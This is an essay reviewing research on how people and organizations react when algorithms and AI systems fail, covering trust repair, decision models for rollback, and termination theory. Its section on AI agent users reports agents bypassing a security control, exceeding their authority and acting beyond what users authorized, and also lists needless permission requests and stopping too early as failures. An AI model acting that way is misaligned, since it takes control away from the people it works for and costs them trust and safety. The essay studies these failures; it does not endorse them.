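In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and could then revise their guess. Some were told that the advice came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. On average, they moved 30% of the way toward the advice when it was attributed to people and 45% when it was attributed to an algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (21% and 37%) and romantic attraction (26% and 38%). In a separate survey, 119 researchers were asked to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to favour human advice.

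In a separate test, 88% of participants chose to base their pay on an algorithm's estimate rather than another person's, and 66% chose the algorithm's over their own. None of them had seen it make a mistake, so the results of the two sets of experiments are more consistent than their titles suggest. Seeing a mistake doesn't always reverse the preference, however. Logg and colleagues cite older studies in which people continued to favour the advice of an "expert system" after seeing it err.

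Financial advice is another exception to any general aversion to algorithms. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), 57.7% of participants initially adopted an algorithm's advice and 56% adopted a human adviser's. By the seventh day, the algorithm was 16.3 points ahead. The researchers suspect that their online participants were unusually comfortable with technology.

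Two large reviews found that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the setting. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal approach, and favoured humans by 0.50 otherwise. People tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales, according to MIT Sloan. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a small average resistance to AI of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 measurements. This resistance had shrunk towards zero in the most recent years and was weaker in more realistic studies.

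Neither review isolates what happens after a failure. But if people now start out less resistant to AI, they will delegate more to it, and more of them will see it fail.

### Apologies, explanations and repeated failures

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a robot that first delivered materials successfully, then failed by design, then showed a sad face and apologized. Average trust rose from 65.3 at the start to 76.5 after the successful delivery, fell to 57.0 after the failure, and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, which involved gathering information, trust fell by about 20 points and recovered 38% of that loss after the apology. Some of the recovery might have happened without an apology, since people calm down. A trust score is also a weaker measure than a choice with money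 at stake.

Some explanations of a failure repair trust better than others. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which apologies helped when people attributed the failure to a lack of competence. In another study it cites, blaming outside factors repaired trust best and admitting a lack of integrity repaired it worst. This gives companies an awkward incentive, because the explanation that best repairs trust may not be true. Cruise's false report about its 2023 crash shows the risk of acting on that incentive.

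*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews research showing that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise does more damage than a simpler apology would have. For chatbots, *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that users broadly prefer an apology that explains the error. The study had no comparison group without an apology, and it measured which apology people liked rather than whether they used the chatbot again.

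None of these remedies fixes the fault. An apology changes how people feel about the system's next attempt but does not change the chance that it will fail. An apology that persuades people to keep using a system that is still broken makes the outcome worse.

### Users of AI agents who say they would delegate again

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on agents. In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users each read descriptions of five kinds of failure from a list of 23. They rated on five-point scales how serious each failure was and how likely they would be to delegate again.

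The severity of a failure affected how willing people were to delegate again. Willingness was lowest after the bypassing of a security control, which was among the most serious failures. It averaged 2.14, about 0.9 points lower than for other failures. Users considered needless requests for permission and stopping too early much less serious.

People who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again than people who thought the failure plausible but had not experienced it. This looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion, but Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users of agents, so people who had given up on agents after a bad failure were unlikely to be in the sample. The ratings also record only what people said they would do, whereas the earlier forecasters gave up real money.

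The users' remedies were mostly modest. The most common was a repair, changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of longer-term remedies. After an agent exceeded its authority, users more often proposed limiting its tools or what it could do without asking, which narrows its authority or restores the need for approval. People who had only imagined a failure proposed such limits more often than people who had experienced one. The US banks that restricted their agents after failures at other companies fit this pattern, though a survey of 73 individuals is weak evidence about banks.

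An agent can also lose its user's trust without making an error. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students who knew chatbots but were new to agents delegated tasks to OpenClaw, which can send emails, write files and run commands. Mittal and colleagues report that the students often regretted delegating when the agent went beyond what they had authorized, even if they rated the final output a success. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is.

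### What changes inside an organization

Participants in experiments see every mistake next to the right answer within seconds, while managers mostly see complaints and monthly totals. Mittal and colleagues found that the failures users considered most serious were also the ones they expected to be hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Algorithm aversion depends on seeing errors, so an organization could react strongly to a chatbot's silly answer but spend years using a system that wrongly cuts benefits if nobody in charge sees those errors.

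Participants also lose their own money when they choose badly. Zillow bore its own losses and left home buying within months, while the officials who ran Robodebt didn't have to pay the debts. Managers have other personal incentives. In the model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a worker might override a more accurate algorithm to look skilled.

The experiments probably overstate how readily an organization will abandon an algorithm once it has dismissed the people who used to do the work. A participant who rejects the model can simply start forecasting, but Michigan had cut hundreds of jobs when it introduced MiDAS and couldn't have gone back to its old methods overnight. Returning to manual operation was easier for Washington's Metro, which already had an operator in every cab.

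Expertise may make people less receptive to algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting tasks to 70 US national security professionals, who put little weight on any advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public. Confident specialists who regain decision authority after a failure may be slow to use even a repaired system. Outside pressure can add to this reluctance. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) warn that government agencies may face serious public resistance to algorithms that outperform people.

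### How to tell an overreaction from a justified rollback

A rollback is an overreaction if the organization could have known that the replacement would do more harm than the original system. For example, an office might decide 10,000 cases a year with an algorithm that is wrong 10% of the time, when its clerks would be wrong 15% of the time. The algorithm might be wrong in 5% of the 8,000 simple cases and 30% of the 2,000 complex ones, while the clerks would be wrong in 15% of each.

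| Who decides | Errors a year |
|---|---|
| The algorithm | 400 + 600 = 1,000 |
| Clerks | 1,500 |
| The algorithm for simple cases, clerks for complex ones | 400 + 300 = 700 |
| The algorithm, with a clerk approving each decision | 700 + 180 = 880 |

In the last row, clerks are assumed to catch 30% of the algorithm's mistakes and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct decisions. If all errors do equal harm, replacing the algorithm with clerks adds 500 errors, so it is an overreaction. Narrowing the algorithm's authority prevents 300 errors, so it is justified even though the clerks make more errors than the algorithm on average.

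An algorithm that errs less often than clerks can still do more harm if its mistakes are worse. If the algorithm errs in 10% of cases and the clerks in 15%, the clerks do less harm overall when the algorithm's average mistake is more than 1.5 times as damaging as theirs. For example, if each of the algorithm's mistakes costs a household $900, because payments stop until an appeal succeeds, and each clerk's mistake costs $500, the expected harm per case is $90 for the algorithm and $75 for the clerks. The office then has to decide whether preventing $15 of harm per case is worth the clerk's time.

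The 10% is also an estimate, and a failure can be a good reason to revise it. Suppose the manager thinks there is a one in five chance that the algorithm's true error rate is 30%, and that otherwise it is 10%. The expected rate is then 14%, slightly better than the clerks' rate. She checks one case at random and finds it wrong. The probability of the higher rate rises to three in seven and the expected rate to about 19%, so this single error is enough to make the clerks the better choice. But if she had learned of the same case through a complaint, it should hardly have changed her estimate, because even at a 10% error rate the algorithm makes about 20 mistakes a week. To learn more, she would need to know how many complaints there were, or check more cases at random.

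Error rates alone don't always determine whether a rollback is justified. The Dutch court stopped SyRI because outsiders couldn't check it, and that objection would have applied even if SyRI had made fewer errors than the investigators. A suspension may also be right just after a failure, when nobody knows the error rate, but become an overreaction once testing has shown that the system is safer than the alternative. This may have happened with Washington's trains.

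## Why organizations reverse or persist: the theories tested

A manager can know that an algorithm does more harm than clerks would and still have a financial reason to keep it, because the organization keeps the savings while much of the harm may fall on customers, passengers or people on benefits.

### A model of the choice

Suppose automation saves an organization *b* a month compared with having people do the work. Each month there is a probability *p* that the system fails and causes a loss *L*, and the organization bears a share *s* of that loss. On average, keeping the system costs the organization *spL* − *b* a month. Going back to people costs *K* once, for hiring, training and rearranging the work. If no repair is available, a rollback pays over the next *T* months when

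*T*(*spL* − *b*) > *K*

With *b* = 1, *p* = 0.02, *L* = 200, *K* = 12 and *T* = 24, the expected loss is 4 a month. If the organization bears all of it (*s* = 1), the left side is 24 × (4 − 1) = 72, well above *K*, so a rollback benefits the organization. If it bears a fifth (*s* = 0.2), its own expected loss is 0.8 a month, which is less than the 1 it saves. The left side is then −4.8 and the organization persists, while other people's expected loss is about 77 over the two years. With these numbers, a rollback benefits the organization only if its share of the loss exceeds 37.5%.

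The organization can also make a repair that costs 10 and cuts *p* to 0.002. The table gives the organization's savings over two years, minus its share of the expected losses and any one-off cost.

| Choice | It bears the whole loss | It bears a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | −72 | +4.8 |
| Repair it | +4.4 | +12.1 |
| Roll it back | −12 | −12 |

Repair beats rollback in both columns, and an organization that bore only 12% of the loss would still pay for the repair. An organization would therefore roll back for purely financial reasons only if the repair were missing, slow or doubtful. A one in five chance that the repair does nothing is enough to make rollback the better choice at *s* = 1, if the organization can't find out within the two years whether the repair worked. Knight Capital could fix its router and tighten its controls, so it kept trading by machine. Zillow's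 managers didn't believe they could make forecasting safe at the size the business needed.

The formula does not depend on whether a failure has already happened. At *p* = 0.02, a system has a 62% chance of running for two years without a failure, yet a manager who knew *p* and bore the whole loss would roll it back on the first day. Real managers have to guess *p*. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 90% chance that *p* is 0.002 and a 10% chance that it is 0.02. The expected loss is 0.76 a month, so she keeps the system. After one failure, the probability of the higher rate rises to about 53% and the expected loss to 2.3 a month, and rolling back becomes the better choice. A failure at another organization with a similar system should have much the same effect, which may be why US banks restricted their AI agents after other companies' incidents.

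### Who bears the loss

The contrast between Zillow's quick exit and Robodebt's long run best fits the explanation that organizations reverse sooner when they bear the losses, since only Zillow paid for its own errors. In Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, each false debt or fraud penalty counted as money recovered until somebody overturned it, so the agencies effectively gained from their errors in the meantime.

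But whoever pays for a failure usually also sees it, and people in experiments turned against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Seeing the failure could therefore explain the contrast about as well as paying for it does.

Two cases fit this theory badly. Opendoor bore its own losses, which were larger than Zillow's, but kept buying homes. Australia's employment department paused unlawful benefit cancellations in 2024 on legal advice, when it had paid for very little of the harm.

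The model also assumes that *L* is a number. A regulator can put a value on a death for planning purposes, but the Dutch court that stopped SyRI objected to secrecy and a loss of privacy without putting a value on either. Leaving such harms out of *L* makes persistence look less harmful than it is.

### Whether outside pressure works by raising the share

Courts, journalists and regulators could make an organization bear more of the loss. Robodebt is a plausible example. If one recipient in a hundred had appealed and won, the government would have lost about 1% of the money it had wrongly claimed, whereas the Federal Court test case put all of it at risk. The government conceded before a ruling, which fits this account, but ministers may have done so because they accepted that the scheme was unlawful.

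A fine adds little pressure when the organization already bears the loss. Knight Capital's $12 million penalty was under 3% of what it had lost in 45 minutes. In the model, extra pressure changes what an organization does only if it pushes the organization's share of the loss past a threshold. Where a cheap repair exists, the organization reaches the threshold for repair long before the threshold for rollback.

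Many interventions work without changing the share *s*. The US aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX, and a judge in Arkansas struck down the home-care formula. Neither the airlines nor the state could pay to continue. A ban removes the choice, so no value of *b* or *s* would predict the reversal. The press can also change what people believe about *p*, as reporting on Pennsylvania's child-welfare algorithm may have done in Oregon. Raising *s* is therefore one of several ways to prompt a reversal, and it probably matters most when an organization expects to refund everyone it harmed.

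Settlement money may come too late to influence the people in charge. Australia agreed to the second Robodebt settlement almost six years after the scheme stopped raising debts based on averaged income.

### Why a boss approves without checking

The model treats the organization as one person who knows what the system is doing. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) drops that assumption and distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss may have formal authority while a better-informed subordinate has real authority.

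In their theory, both can spend effort learning which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss succeeds, she picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be worse. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

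*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

Each unit increase in *E* is therefore worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to the boss, so she has less reason to check proposals as they get better. If *B* is 100, the increase is worth 46 when the subordinate finds a project 90% of the time and α is 0.6, but only 5 when the subordinate always finds one and α is 0.95.

If software takes the subordinate's place, α can stand for how well its choices serve the office. An office whose software is nearly always right then has good reason to stop checking its decisions, so a rare but serious fault could last longest in the best systems. Aghion and Tirole also show that bosses check less when they oversee many subordinates or have to decide quickly. Staff who must approve hundreds of software decisions a day are in both situations.

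This fits Michigan, where many fraud findings were wrong even when staff were involved. It also fits the unlawful Australian cancellations, where lawyers and policy staff each relied on the other. It fits Robodebt less well, because some officials had legal advice against income averaging before the scheme began.

Part of the theory doesn't apply to software. A subordinate given formal authority works harder to find good projects because his boss can no longer overrule him. Overruling software doesn't reduce its effort, so taking authority back from it should do less harm than taking it from a manager, at least in this respect. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) goes further and argues that formal authority always stays with the boss, who can overturn any decision a subordinate makes.

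Aghion and Tirole allow for a boss who lets the subordinate start without approval but can stop him later at a cost. She stops him only when the gain exceeds the cost, which is how *K* works in the model above. An organization with a *K* of 12 will tolerate any expected net loss up to 12, so it is sometimes rational to keep using a system known to be faulty.

Aghion and Tirole also describe a legal view that a boss with the power to intervene should be liable for harm to outsiders when the subordinate can't afford the damages. A program has no money, so the argument seems at least as strong for software, and applying it would raise *s*.

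### Lost skill and dependence

*K* may also grow while the machine is running. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws mainly on factories and chemical plants where operators watch an automatic process and take over when it goes wrong. An experienced operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so after years of monitoring, an experienced operator can become like an inexperienced one. The operator then has to take over when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual.

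Knowledge fades similarly, and people who learn it only in a classroom may never properly acquire it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose successors would lack their skills. Even skilled operators need time to get a feel for the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do this, but someone responding to an alarm can't. People also can't watch reliably for rare faults, because they can pay attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour.

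In the model, a rollback is worth 24 × (2 − 1) = 24 over the two years to an organization that bears half the loss. If *K* starts at 12 and rises by 1 a month as experienced staff leave, the organization no longer gains from a rollback after the first year.

Michigan, which cut jobs, best fits the lost-skill explanation, and Washington's Metro is the best counterexample. Metro could return to manual driving after 33 years of automatic operation because its operators had stayed in the cabs. Lost skill may depend less on a system's age than on whether people still practise the work. Arkansas replaced one standardized assessment with another after only about two years, evidently more because it wanted consistency than because it was short of nurses.

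Bainbridge also knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. They took authority back without a failure or an order, perhaps to keep their skills and status. A rollback like that would almost certainly not appear in public records.

Other processes can come to depend on a system, which raises *K* even if everyone remembers how to do the work without it. MCAS is the extreme case, because the 737 MAX couldn't meet US rules without it or a substitute. Dependence also fits the finding by Johnson and colleagues that stand-alone products were easier to drop.

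People outside the organization can also depend on a programme. Carhart (1975), in *The Relationship Between Termination of Policies and Contract Law*, pointed out that people who make substantial changes because of a government programme's promises, such as starting job training, may have legal rights to protect. Zillow similarly had ordinary contractual obligations to the owners whose homes it had already agreed to buy.

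### Competitors

Competition can raise *b*, because a company that returns to manual work may lose customers to rivals that don't. If *b* rises from 1 to 4 in the model, the organization no longer gains from a rollback, even when it bears the whole loss. That fits Knight Capital, whose large competitors all traded by machine. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues more generally that when organizations seem to commit the sunk cost fallacy, the cause is probably something like competition rather than individual psychology.

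Customers can also push a company to reverse, by leaving when its automated system serves them badly. Klarna brought people back into its customer service after some customers said they preferred dealing with a person. In home buying, Zillow left and Opendoor stayed in the same market, so competition explains less than whether a company had another source of income. Benefits agencies have no competitors, so they must have had other reasons to persist.

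### Why public programmes can be hard to end

Well before governments automated many decisions, political scientists were asking why failing programmes survive. According to Birchall's *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs*, Eugene Bardach wrote in 1976 that ending a policy is "exceedingly difficult", and that governments seldom try and seldom succeed. When they do succeed, the policy ends either abruptly, usually through a single decision after a long struggle and a change of power, or gradually, as money runs out.

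DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, gave six reasons why government policies and organizations last so long. Birchall explains the six obstacles in deLeon's 1978 version:

- Officials dislike finding that the thinking behind a programme was wrong.
- Founders design programmes to survive a change of government.
- A programme can take up a new purpose, as the March of Dimes charity did when a vaccine made its work on polio less necessary.
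- Staff, clients and others with an interest in the programme organize to defend it.
- Legal procedures slow the ending down.
- Ending a programme writes off the money already spent, and a replacement costs more.

Some of these obstacles apply to software. PredPol's maker changed the company's name and slogan when predictive policing became unpopular, which resembles adopting a new purpose. The cost of a replacement is part of *K*. But staff and users make up most of the coalitions that defend a hospital or a training school, whereas people whose benefits an algorithm has cut will not campaign to keep it, and a rollback may create jobs for clerks. In the welfare cases, the law also made rollback easier rather than harder, because rules on fair procedure helped opponents stop the systems.

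*Policy Evaluation and Program Termination* (DeLeon, 1982) identifies cost, inefficiency and political ideology as the reasons for ending programmes, with ideology seemingly the most important. Birchall found the same in New Zealand, where a new government ended two carbon-reduction programmes after the 2008 election. Robodebt doesn't fit this pattern, because the parties that launched it were still in power when it stopped. Ideology better explains the public inquiry that followed a change of government.

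Birchall also summarizes a later theory by Adam and colleagues that may suit software better. When politicians strongly want to end an organization but it is strong enough to resist, the result tends to be reform instead. Michigan's decision to keep MiDAS and restore human approval looks much like this, though the state might have done the same simply because the system was useful and cheap to fix.

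The evidence goes against the claim that public bodies hardly ever end. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed 12 articles and concluded that such bodies are "far from immortal". In one study that counted even a change of name as an ending, 58% of the organizations ended within 23 years. In another, which didn't count a change of name alone, 109 of 153 (71%) did. Researchers who count only complete abolition will find fewer endings, so the rate depends on the definition, as it does for rollbacks.

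Some remedies would lower *K*. In *On tolerating policy and organizational termination*, Biller (1976) suggested insurance policies, savings banks and salvage specialists to make endings less painful. DeLeon wanted agencies to have incentives to evaluate their own programmes and end the poor ones.

### Refusing to admit a mistake

Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to commit more to a failing choice because they made it themselves. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 business students played an executive who allocated research money between a company's two divisions. Some chose which division to fund first, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. They all then saw how that division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million, while the other groups gave it roughly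 $8 million to $10 million.

Later results are weaker. FORRT's replication database has an entry for Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, that lists one replication with mixed results and one that failed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. The effect may exist, but its size is uncertain, and the evidence comes from people role-playing as managers for about an hour.

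If escalation were the main reason organizations persist, most reversals should come after a change of leader. That happened in Illinois, where a new director declined to renew the child-welfare program. But Rich Barton closed the home-buying business he had championed at Zillow, and Klarna's chief executive brought people back after promoting its chatbot. The government's long defence of Robodebt looks like escalation, but the government was also passing most of the loss to other people, which alone could explain why it persisted.

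Fear of blame can have the same effect without any self-deception. In the model, a rollback at *s* = 1 leaves the organization 60 better off than doing nothing, but the manager who bought the system may get none of that gain and still have to explain the purchase. After a death, though, keeping the system on may put the manager's career at greater risk, which could help explain why Uber stopped its test cars in four cities at once. Fear of blame can therefore explain both keeping a system and rolling it back, so it is little help in predicting which will happen unless one knows in advance whom people will hold responsible.

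A common recommendation is to have someone other than the original decision-maker judge whether a project should continue. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organization and found conditional support (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). The evidence for holding managers accountable for how they decide, as well as for results, is less encouraging. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication of an influential study of accountability, even though the researchers kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as they could.
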